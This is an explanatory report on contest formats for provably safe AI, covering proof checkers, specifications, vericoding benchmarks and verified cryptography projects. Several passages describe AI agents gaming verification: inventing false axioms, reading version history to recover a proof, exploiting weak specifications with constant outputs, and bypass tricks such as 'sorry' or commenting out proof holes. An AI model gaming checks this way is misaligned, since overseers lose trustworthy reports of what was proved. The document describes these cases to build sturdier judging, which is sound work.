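# Candidate formats for a grand challenge in provable or guaranteed-safe AI

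## What a safety guarantee contains and what a challenge has to judge

Guaranteed safe AI is an approach to AI safety whose supporters want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour, in addition to test results. A grand challenge is a public contest with a stated goal, a fixed way of judging entries and prize money. In a grand challenge for guaranteed safe AI, people, companies or AI agents would submit systems with safety proofs, and a sponsor would pay for those that pass the judging. Most of the difficulty in designing such a contest arises because a computer can decide whether a proof is valid, but not whether it proves what people wanted.

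Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its name. They argue that tests alone cannot vouch for a system that could do serious damage. Testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places: OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their comparison is with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (The comparison is a little generous. Nobody searches a bridge for the one load its engineers forgot, and people will do exactly that to an AI system.)

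### The three parts, and a car that has to stop

A guarantee in this sense has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of what the system must and must not do. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification under the world model. A much smaller version of driving, one of the eight worked examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give, shows how the parts fit together.

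Suppose an AI system drives a car, and the only worry is that it might run into something standing still in its lane. The world model can consist of two facts about the car: it starts braking at most $t$ seconds after its sensors pick up an obstacle, and its brakes then slow it by at least $b$ metres per second every second. At speed $v$ the car therefore needs at most

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

metres to stop. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with half a second's delay and $b = 5$, that is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The specification is one line: the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero. The verifier has to establish that this line holds at every moment of every drive the model allows. One way is to prove that the car never goes faster than it can stop within the stretch of road its sensors show to be clear. A test drive covers one speed and one obstacle, whereas the proof covers all of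 them.

A small program between the AI system and the pedals, called a gatekeeper, can block every command that would break the stopping rule. The proof then only has to cover the gatekeeper, so nobody has to understand the AI system. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has planned a research programme around this idea.

In the formal definition, a policy $\pi$ chooses actions, and a world model $m$ gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification $\psi$ gives each pair $(\pi, m)$ a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Because $\psi$ takes the model as an input, the same driving policy can score 1 under a model of dry roads and much less under a model of ice, so organisers who leave the model vague haven't defined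 what they are paying for. Because the model gives a *set* of distributions, modellers who can't predict what a pedestrian will do can list everything the pedestrian might do and require the specification to hold in each case.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of a safety guarantee by how much safety it would bring. For specifications, the scale runs from no specification, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. No sponsor could set a contest at the top of that scale, so a realistic contest would use hand-written rules. Contests in pure software are easier in one way, because a rule about a program's inputs and outputs needs no world model, unlike a rule about what happens to people on the road.

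### Why a contest can admit entrants nobody trusts

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that mechanically decides whether a proof is valid, and its small trusted core is called the kernel. A checker for Metamath, a language that can express ordinary mathematics, fits in 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. With a two-symbol alphabet, there are about $10^{30}$ strings of length 100, and a checker can check any one of them in about a hundred steps. Splitting the proof into two halves of fifty symbols cuts the search to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ strings,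 which is why it helps to look for intermediate results.

So the judge doesn't need to know who or what wrote a proof, or with what motives. In 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), it ran to 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. No human jury could read a proof that long, but a jury doesn't need to read it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

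People do have to read the specification, and a real one can be very short. Slides from Lean (2026) show the theorem that an AI system proved about its own Lean version of zlib, a compression library. Leaving out some technical detail, it is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

for all data $x$ and every compression level, provided the limit on output size is at least the size of $x$. That is a useful thing to know about a compression library. It would also be true of a pair of programs that compress nothing and hand the data straight back. The AI-written version passed zlib's test suite as well, which presumably rules that out, but the theorem alone does not.

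A guarantee's trusted base is everything it relies on without proof. This includes the checker, the compiler that turns code into machine instructions, the runtime (support code that every program in the language needs), the hardware, and the model of the environment.

### Four ways a proved system can still fail

A checker may accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported a reduced version, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In a contest with prize money, an entrant could use such a bug to collect the prize without a valid proof.

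The specification may be inadequate. The rule about the car is too weak, since it allows the car to swerve onto the pavement and hit someone there. A car that never leaves the garage also satisfies it, so a contest has to demand some useful work as well. A rule that keeps the car 15 metres from every object is too strong, because it forbids parking. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give a less contrived example, in which a specification may not guarantee that a request takes effect at most once. If the request is a payment, a system proved to meet such a specification may charge a customer twice. For decades, cryptographers have proved schemes secure that later failed, sometimes because the proof was wrong and sometimes because the formal definition of "secure" was.

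The world model may be wrong. On ice, $b$ might be 2 instead of 5, and the car then needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the car hits the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the guarantee to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a specification proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, this bound is only about 37%. They also propose monitoring the model's predictions while the system runs, and handing control to a trustworthy backup when those predictions don't match what happens.

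Finally, some other piece of the trusted base may fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a verified zlib with machine-generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code showed no memory errors. But the Lean runtime, which is unverified C++, had a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw attackers use to take over machines. The paper also reports a way to make the program stop working, which it attributes to a missing specification.

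An older and more systematic study, *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017), found the same pattern. It identified sixteen bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across many computers. Two were in specifications, and the largest group came from wrong assumptions about the unverified components around the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues also searched the proved protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs there. Three systems is a small sample, but I know of no reason to expect AI-written proofs to change this pattern, because the bugs were not in the proofs.

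A proof checker detects none of the last three failures, because it takes the specification and the world model as given and does not check how the compiler or the hardware behaves. A second, independently written checker can catch a bug in the first one, but a contest needs some other kind of judge for the remaining failures.

### What makes a contest a grand challenge

Computer scientists used the term "grand challenge" before it was attached to prize money. *The Verifying Compiler* (Hoare, 2003) described a grand challenge as a research community's commitment to a common goal, requiring perhaps a thousand person-years of work over ten years or more, which need not wait for special funding. Hoare listed seventeen criteria, among them that a challenge be testable (anyone can measure success or failure at any time) and incremental (it breaks down into intermediate goals). The paper's example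 was a compiler that proves programs correct before running them, a direct predecessor of the contests considered here. Hoare measured separately how much of a program's intended behaviour the specification covers and how automatic the verification is. Many later contests do not measure both, although measuring coverage does not establish that the specification is right.

The prize-money sense comes from contests such as the driverless-car races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in 2004, 2005 and 2007. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge applied the format to AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Three neighbouring arrangements are easy to confuse with a grand challenge:

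- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run it at any time, and a high score earns no money.
- Under a grant programme, a sponsor picks a team in advance and pays as the work proceeds. GSA's *Prize competitions*, guidance for US federal agencies, draws the line here: a prize rewards work that people have already done, and only winners receive it.
- A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each find of a certain kind, usually a flaw. It has no overall winner.

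A grand challenge can contain all of these, with a benchmark as the qualifying round, grants for the finalists and a bounty for anyone who breaks a finalist's entry. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026), by Challenge Works, which has run over 100 such contests, recommends these prizes where the goal is clear and the best route to it is not. Guaranteed safe AI only partly fits that description, because although the best route is unclear, the goal is only as clear as the specification.

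Whatever the format, the organisers have to settle six things before they open it:

- The task, including the world model and who writes the specification. If the sponsor writes it, entrants compete on code and proofs. If entrants write it, somebody has to judge it.
- The submission: typically a program or controller, its proof, and everything needed to rebuild both.
- The judge. A proof checker can handle the proof, and tests, simulations or a panel of people have to handle what the checker can't.
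- The attack phase, a period before the money moves in which outsiders look for a counterexample, meaning a reproducible case in which the system breaks the guarantee claimed for it.
- Release rules for the code, the proofs and any attack tools. Entrants in modern prize contests usually keep their intellectual property, as Challenge Works (2026) notes in a review of the research, and that may sit badly with letting strangers inspect everything.
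- Payment, either to the first entrant past a threshold or to the best entry at a deadline, and how much of it to hold back until the attack phase ends.

These choices interact badly when somebody finds a hole in the specification halfway through the challenge. If the organisers keep the rules, they may have to pay for a system that exploits the hole. If they change the rules, entrants lose finished proofs, and the same review warns that frequent changes drive participants away.

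### What people have proposed so far

Tegmark and Omohundro close their paper with thirteen challenge problems, the last of them a group of six applications. They offer these as research directions, with no prizes or judging rules, and they don't sort them by who could judge an answer. Sorted that way, the list looks roughly like this:

| Who could judge an answer | Problems |
|---|---|
| Mostly a machine | Automating formal verification; proving limits on the probability that a program does something undesirable; automatically extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned, using a database of networks with known answers |
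| A machine for the proof, people for the specification or the physical model | A large database of verified programs with their specifications; tamper detection; trustworthy sensors; hardware that inspectors can check for hidden flaws; networks that survive attack; AI that expires on a set date, runs only in permitted places, or stops when its supply of digital tokens stops; software with access only to what it needs |
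| People | Formal frameworks for quantum programs, for hardware and for governance; a set of "Asimov-style laws" precise enough to serve as specifications |

The top row is the easiest to turn into a contest. In the neural-network problem, for instance, organisers could train a network to sort lists, give it to entrants, and check whether the program they recover also sorts lists. But the top row covers only software and mathematics, and the problems closest to physical harm are in lower rows. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even a guarantee of that property depends on a trusted base that is hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

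In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro drew up a further list of fourteen projects, two of which could almost serve as contest rules. One is to show that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. The other is to build a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. A sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have attempted the lock or the attempt would have failed. The two sides then discussed questions that a contest would also have to settle, such as whether using an odd custom-built device counts as picking, how many copies of the lock are needed in case someone bends a part during the trial, and who decides whether the definition in the proof is fair. They agreed on at least three copies and an outside arbiter. Some months later the person betting on the lock put its chances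 below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started.

Events have favoured the optimists on software. In reply to the critique *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro accepted most of its specific objections, including that few people use formal methods, but he expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics within the decade, and they have. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps, and wanted humans to remain in charge of the specification, with AI assistance. Three years later AI systems produce proofs millions of lines long, and specification looks like the bottleneck.

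That shift suggests four questions to ask of any proposed format. The first is whether it scores the specification as well as the proof, because a contest that scores only proofs now rewards the part that AI is already good at. The second is whether its world model and trusted base resemble those of a system somebody would actually use. Researchers may learn a lot from a proof about a toy car that is of little use to a car maker. The third is whether its products could do harm, since a tool that tries to prove a program free of flaws will often reveal a flaw when it fails. The fourth is whether anyone can fund it, including the slow and expensive human work of judging specifications, which a proof checker cannot do.

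## Contests in writing verified code at scale

A contest in writing verified software is the easiest of the candidate formats to run, because a proof checker can do most of the judging. The core task is vericoding, in which an AI model writes code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a plain-language request without any proof of correctness.

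### One entry from start to finish

One task in their benchmark asks for a function that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so 3 is [1, 1] and 4 is [0, 0, 1]. The organiser supplies a definition of the value $V$ of a list. The empty list has value 0, and a list with first digit $x_0$ and remaining digits $x'$ has value

$$V(x) = x_0 + 2V(x').$$

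The specification is then short. If $x$ and $y$ contain only 0s and 1s, so does $\text{add}(x, y)$, and

$$V(\text{add}(x, y)) = V(x) + V(y).$$

The entrant's AI receives a file with these lines and two holes, one for the code and one for the proof. An obvious way to fill the first hole is school addition with a carry. At each position the function adds the digits $a$ and $b$ and the incoming carry $c$, writes a digit $s$ and passes on a carry $c'$, so that $a + b + c = s + 2c'$. The proof goes by induction. Suppose the function already handles the remaining digits $x'$ and $y'$ correctly. Then its answer has the value

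$$s + 2(c' + V(x') + V(y')) = a + b + c + 2V(x') + 2V(y') = c + V(x) + V(y),$$

and starting with no carry gives the theorem. (The cases where one list runs out first need a few more lines.) In Lean, the entrant has to spell all of this out for the kernel.

Judging has two stages. A script first searches the submission for known ways to bypass the proof, such as altering the specification or leaving in a `sorry`, the word that marks an unfinished proof in Lean. Then the proof checker runs on the whole file. If either stage fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a subtler trick that no model tried, which is to open a comment in one hole and close it in the next, commenting out everything in between.

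Two submissions that the organiser might not want would also pass. In Lean, the definition of $V$ is a working program, so the entrant can convert both lists to ordinary integers, add them and convert back, without doing any binary arithmetic. In Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, such definitions exist only for the proof and can't run, which makes this shortcut harder. The second submission could append a million zeros to the high end of every answer without changing its value, so the specification is too weak for anyone who cares about memory.

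### Changing what the entrant has to write

A contest with fixed specifications tests only code and proofs. Organisers can make it more like real work by giving entrants a requirement in plain language and asking them to write the specification too. Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, tests all three parts. According to *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the best model of the time, with one try per task, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%, and valid proofs for only 3.6%. Verina comes with reference specifications, but new problems have none until somebody writes them, so a contest that uses new problems needs another way to judge entrants' specifications.

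Another change would be to give entrants code they can't alter. In vericoding, a model may rewrite its program to make the proof easier, but a company with a working library wants a proof about that library, including any old code optimised for speed. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested their system CryptoProver on this kind of task, using curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. They kept the code, the specifications of its public functions and a library of trusted facts fixed, while an AI agent wrote the specifications of the internal functions and all the proofs. Letting the agent write specifications is less risky than it may sound, because if an internal specification is too weak, the proof of some public function that relies on it will fail.

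The agent finished in 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. The library's developers had needed three people for five months to verify it.

A contest organiser can learn at least as much from an earlier version of the system. It reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations, but a manual audit found eleven "proofs" that rested on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false for some inputs. Five more proofs worked locally but broke something elsewhere in the library. The prompt had forbidden both. A program enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. In fresh sessions the model proved corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45, so it was capable of the job. Sun and colleagues ended up with eight automatic checks, one of which rejects any round in which the agent reads source code from the project's version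 history, where the original proof was still available. A contest would need all eight checks from the first day, because its entrants have money at stake.

### How long a fixed set of tasks lasts

The benchmark from Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Many of them state the same problem in up to three languages. Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus leave most of the proof work to an automatic solver. In Lean, entrants have to write more of the proof themselves. The headline results of September 2025 count a task as solved if any of nine off-the-shelf models solved it, and single models solved considerably fewer tasks.

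Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *AlgoVeri*, made the languages easier to compare by stating 77 classical algorithms in all three with identical requirements.

| Language | Bursuc and colleagues: any of nine models | Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 7.8% |

Since the algorithms are the same, the drop from 40.3% to 7.8% in the last column must come from the languages and how well models knew them. If a contest let entrants choose the language, most would presumably choose Dafny, and the ranking would partly measure that choice. The number of attempts allowed can also decide who wins. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated repair tripled Gemini 3's pass rate in Dafny, while the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

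Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the solved tasks by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Solving these tasks was not worth much, because the tasks as written did not always match what their designers intended.

These scores come from models of about 2025, and results on an older benchmark suggest they will soon be out of date. On DafnyBench, where the code is given and the model only has to get it verified, the best score was 68% in June 2024. By September 2025 a single model had reached 89%, and the seven models with reported scores had together solved 97% of the tasks, so the benchmark was useful for little more than a year. Solutions to the vericoding tasks are typically under 100 lines long, whereas by August 2026 an agent could fill in the proofs for a whole production library.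 A sponsor who offered a prize for the 2025 tasks today would probably be paying for results that any subscriber to a good model can get.

Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent models from seeing the answers in training, but a contest meant to run for several years also needs tasks that get harder as models improve.

### From Rust to Lean in production code

Existing codebases are the obvious source of larger tasks. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the library that provides most of the cryptography in Windows. Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt from C to Rust, and the proofs cover the Rust code.

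A tool called Charon takes the intermediate form that the Rust compiler produces on its way to machine code. A second tool, Aeneas, translates this into Lean functions, and people or AI agents prove theorems about them. One small function, simplified from SymCrypt, replaces a number $x$ by its remainder on division by 3329 without a slow division. It multiplies $x$ by 1,290,168, which is $2^{32}/3329$ rounded up, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3329 times the quotient from $x$. For $x = 5000$ the quotient is 1 and the answer is 1671. The Rust version overwrites $x$ in memory, while the Lean version returns a new number, or an explicit failure if a step overflows. The theorem is that for every $x < 2 \cdot 3329$ the function succeeds and returns the right remainder. After Lean steps through the translated code, three arithmetic facts remain, and an automatic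 tactic proves them.

Judges should check the condition on $x$. Anyone who calls the function has to prove that $x$ meets it. An entrant free to choose the condition could pick one that no number meets, which would make the theorem true but worthless.

Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. Some of the Rust was already deployed, and verification found minor flaws in it. The project also covered experimental code that they do not call production-ready. Early in the project, verifying one layer of one algorithm took about six months. By the end, an agent could formalise, write and verify another algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. They decline to calculate a productivity figure from these times because the tools changed so much during the project.

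This is much better evidence about realism than a benchmark, but it has a large trusted base, which includes the Rust compiler, both translation tools, and hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions and some standard library functions. The proofs don't cover secrets that leak through timing. Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, so people have to model concurrent code by hand.

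Specifications are also unusually easy to write for cryptography, because a public standard already sets out, in pseudocode, what each algorithm must compute. Ho and colleagues copied the standard into Lean line by line, ran the result on official test cases, and proved properties that should follow from it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Few other programs come with such a document. An organiser who picks cryptographic targets therefore gets good specifications easily, but learns little about how entrants would cope without them.

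Scaling up also faces a technical obstacle. Inside proof assistants, the step that turns code and a specification into proof obligations "has not scaled so far", according to slides from Lean in June 2026. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced this obstacle to a minimal challenge problem. It would make a decent side prize because it is small, a machine can judge it, and solving it would benefit many other projects.

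### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is the closest thing to a live grand challenge in verified code. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which also led the work on the vericoding benchmark, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced it in Paris in April 2026. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), a post by a verification company that plans to contribute tools, describes it as a challenge to the community to verify the Signal protocol and app.

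Max Tegmark's slides from the launch, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026), lay out the plan. In the first stage, one group models the protocols and an attacker, and proves security properties of the design. Another uses Aeneas to translate functions from libsignal, Signal's core library, into Lean and proves that they compute what they should, starting with those labeled "shovel-ready" in the slides. The second stage connects the two, so that theorems about the design also apply to the code. The last stage covers how chat sessions are managed and how the protocols work together. Humans write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. The listed collaborators come from Microsoft, Google, Cryspen, the verification firm Galois and several universities.

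The project also has a public display, VeriLib, which shows whether each function has a specification and a proof, and lists every gap and every axiom with a reason for it. This addresses the problem of invented axioms that Sun and colleagues found well, since an outsider can easily see what a claim assumes. But the slides define "done" only by the stages, and include no prize, deadline or judge. In April much of the display was still empty, and the slides included a request for help filling it.

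In November 2026 Google DeepMind did a large part of the job in four weeks. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about libsignal. The theorems cover the handshake in which two users agree on their first key and the "ratchet" that keeps changing keys afterwards. They include forward secrecy (if a key leaks, past messages stay secret) and post-compromise security (protection returns after a temporary break-in). Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. (Google's Sam Schlesinger, one of the authors, appears to be the Samuel Schlesinger on Signal Shot's list of collaborators.)

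They also departed from the approach planned in Paris by writing proofs about the compiled machine code, which removes the Rust compiler and the translation to Lean from the trusted base. They must instead trust a formal description of the processor's instructions. That description and the security specifications total about 26,000 lines.

If Signal Shot had offered a prize for verifying Signal, its organisers would now be arguing about whether DeepMind's proofs qualified. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small command-line program linked with libsignal, for chats between two people. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a news article from VPNLab, lists what they leave out: group chats, use on several devices, the phone apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation. Key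 generation matters because proofs about the later steps don't protect users if an attacker can guess the key. Sun and colleagues open their paper with an example, in which a change made to the cryptographic library OpenSSL for the Debian operating system caused it to generate guessable keys. DeepMind's researchers stated their limits openly, so these omissions don't count against them, but a prize needs a list of required theorems and permitted assumptions, agreed before anyone starts.

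According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents then picked out about 1% of the codebase for a second look. That is sensible inside one company, but in a contest it would let the entrant's agents decide what the judges read. A contest could more easily adopt DeepMind's test with known bugs. The team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the program, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated a security theorem. The specification is therefore at least strong enough to exclude those two bugs.

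### Targets that grow with the models

A single fixed goal is a poor basis for a long contest if one team can get through most of a multi-year plan in a month. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, asks for targets with a "tractability ladder", meaning early goals that are useful by themselves and lead on to harder ones. The call is for grants, but its example targets could be used in a prize contest almost unchanged.

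One candidate target is the boundary of an SSH server. SSH is the standard way for administrators to log in to remote machines, and a single bug in it can expose millions of servers. The attacker is anyone who can send arbitrary bytes to the server without logging in. At the first level, the team verifies the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the encrypted connection and authenticates the user. The program must either process an input as the SSH standards require or reject it, and it must open a session only after a valid login. The second level adds support for running several channels over one connection, and the top level is a complete server that can replace an existing one. The proofs may assume that the cryptographic algorithms and the operating system work.

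Even the easiest level is hard, because ARIA includes concurrency and the handling of operating system interrupts. The 2024 vulnerability that ARIA cites, regreSSHion, was a flaw in this kind of code. Aeneas can't translate such code, so an entrant couldn't just reuse the method that worked for SymCrypt.

The other target concerns WireGuard, software that creates encrypted tunnels between computers. Companies use it to build private networks, and each network needs a control plane, a program that decides which devices may connect and hands out their keys and routes. ARIA wants a verified control plane that stays secure even if an attacker tries to enrol a false device, or takes over a real one and tries to keep using its access after the owner has revoked it. ARIA assumes that the tunnels and the system that issues identities work.

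ARIA's sketch of this specification requires that *only* authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines in question. If $P(d)$ is the set of machines that device $d$ receives the configuration to reach, and $A(d)$ is the set that the access policy allows it to reach, the requirement is $P(d) \subseteq A(d)$. A control plane that never connects anyone satisfies this. Elsewhere ARIA describes the product as computing *exactly* the configuration needed, which means $P(d) = A(d)$ and rules out that solution. The SSH sketch has the same flaw, since a server that rejects every input would pass. ARIA expects teams to sharpen these sketches in discussion with its staff, but a prize contest can't rely on such discussions, and entrants would find the flaw quickly.

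Under ARIA's scheme, each team picks a new target every eight weeks, so the difficulty can follow what the models can do. A prize contest could imitate this by publishing a series of increasingly difficult targets in advance and paying separately for each. The organiser would have to write and test specifications for all of them, including some that nobody may reach and some that a strong team may meet in its first week. This is expensive, but otherwise the organiser would have to write specifications in a hurry while entrants wait.

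### Measuring scale without rewarding the wrong thing

A contest in verified code at scale needs a measure of scale, and lines are the easiest to count. Lines of proof, however, are a nearly useless measure. SymCrypt needed about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust, but better tactics make proofs shorter, so an entrant with worse tools would score higher. Counts can also differ for a single project. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines of proof, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million, presumably because the two figures cover different things.

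Lines of verified *code* are a better measure, though an entrant can pad the total with long, simple functions. A high count also does not mean that the code is correct, because lines proved against a faulty specification count in full. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library, including two in the mathematical specification itself. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with libcrux's developers, so it is not a neutral source.

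The share of a system that the proofs cover is closer to what a user wants to know, but it depends on what counts as the whole system. DeepMind's result can be described as covering all of the main security properties of a small test program, or a modest part of what people mean by Signal. Entrants who can define the system will leave out the hard parts, and those who can choose the order of work will verify the easiest functions first and report 80% coverage with most of the difficulty still to come. The organiser can prevent some of this by fixing a list of public functions and required theorems, weighting each by how much damage a fault in it could do, and giving no credit for internal lemmas.

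Code that is fully covered by proofs can still compute the wrong result. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, describes a key derivation that passed every proof obligation with its parts transposed, and an encoder that was correct for only one of its parameter sets. Known-answer tests would probably have caught both errors, so it makes sense to run them on proved code too.

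Cost per verified line would show whether verification is becoming affordable. ARIA puts the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CryptoProver's $466.99 may be a dramatic improvement, but it covers only the model fees of the successful run. It leaves out the $1,452 spent on the earlier campaign, the time of the people who built the system, and the work of writing the public specifications and the trusted library, which the system received ready-made. A contest that scored cost would push entrants to shift expenses into whatever the rules don't count. Entrants would have to log human hours as well as computing, at list prices, since a company that owns its own model could otherwise report almost any figure. Google describes DeepMind's method as computationally demanding, and a sponsor would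 want to know how much computing it uses.

The most useful measure in practice may be whether proofs can be maintained as the code changes. Software in use changes often, and a proof about an old version does not cover the current one. Some evidence suggests that this upkeep is feasible. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about a new part of Signal's code that run automatically with every change and raise an error if one breaks. Ho and colleagues report that agents now do much of the tedious work of repairing proofs.

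An organiser could test this by freezing the entries, waiting three months, and then applying the changes that the software's developers made in the meantime. The score would be the share of theorems that an entrant's system can prove again within a fixed budget, without changing the specification. Entrants could game this score by proving very little, since a theorem that a program never crashes will still hold after most changes, and a theorem with no content will hold after all of them. So the organiser should mix in some harmful changes, such as reintroduced old bugs, as DeepMind did. The system should repair the proof after a harmless change but fail after a harmful one, ideally pointing to the line at fault. An entry that passes harmful changes as readily as harmless ones has a specification that is too weak, whatever its line count.

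## Scoring whether a specification says what was meant

If entrants write their own specifications, a contest has to score those as well, or it will reward whoever proves the least.

Experience with training AI models suggests that prize money would encourage entrants to look for shortcuts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward for each program the Dafny verifier accepted. Some specifications were so weak that a program returning a constant would pass, and the model earned rewards with such programs. In other tasks, the file already contained a helper function that solved the problem, so the model called it. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write the specifications themselves. A specification earned zero reward if what it promised was always true or if no input could meet its requirements.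 Otherwise, an empty specification that verified could outscore a serious one whose proof failed.

### Too weak and too strong

A program's specification usually has two parts. The precondition $P(x)$ describes the inputs $x$ that the program has to handle, and the postcondition $Q(x, y)$ describes what must be true of the output $y$. The specification accepts a pair $(x, y)$ if $P(x)$ implies $Q(x, y)$. If the precondition excludes an input, the specification accepts any output for it.

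Let $S$ be the set of pairs the specification accepts, and $I$ the set of pairs that people would be happy with. The specification is

$$\text{too weak if } S \not\subseteq I, \qquad \text{too strong if } I \not\subseteq S.$$

It is adequate if $S = I$, and it can be too weak and too strong at once.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists, and the input is [3, 1, 2]. The only right output is [1, 2, 3]. The specification "the output is sorted" accepts that, but it also accepts [7], [0, 0, 0, 0] and the empty list, so a program that throws its input away would pass. Adding "and has three items, with values from 1 to 3" leaves exactly ten outputs:

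[1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2], [1, 1, 3], [1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 3], [1, 3, 3], [2, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3], [2, 3, 3], [3, 3, 3].

Nine of these are wrong. The specification "the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input" accepts only [1, 2, 3].

Replacing "sorted" with "each item is larger than the one before" changes nothing for [3, 1, 2], but no output can then satisfy the specification for [2, 1, 2]. The specification is too strong for a correct sorting program to meet. An entrant whose proof fails for this reason might add a precondition that all items are different. The proof then succeeds, but the specification is now too weak, because it accepts any output for lists with repeats. A judge who tested only [3, 1, 2] would miss both problems.

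Researchers often call specifications "sound" and "complete" instead, but they use these words in opposite senses. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it isn't too strong, while Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call it sound if it isn't too weak.

### What a count of verified programs hides

The usual headline figure is the share of programs that a verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail, and the headline figure reveals only one of them. Take a program that should return the largest number in a list:

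- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but the proof has nothing to do with the specification. The file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, for instance, and the program never promises to meet it.
- The program does promise to meet `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` only requires that the answer isn't negative. For [5, 3, 7] the program may return 0.

Vempaty and colleagues wrote a quick check for the unconnected proofs. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions something defined in the specification file. They applied the check to programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote using an earlier team's method, which generates Python by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones passed the check.

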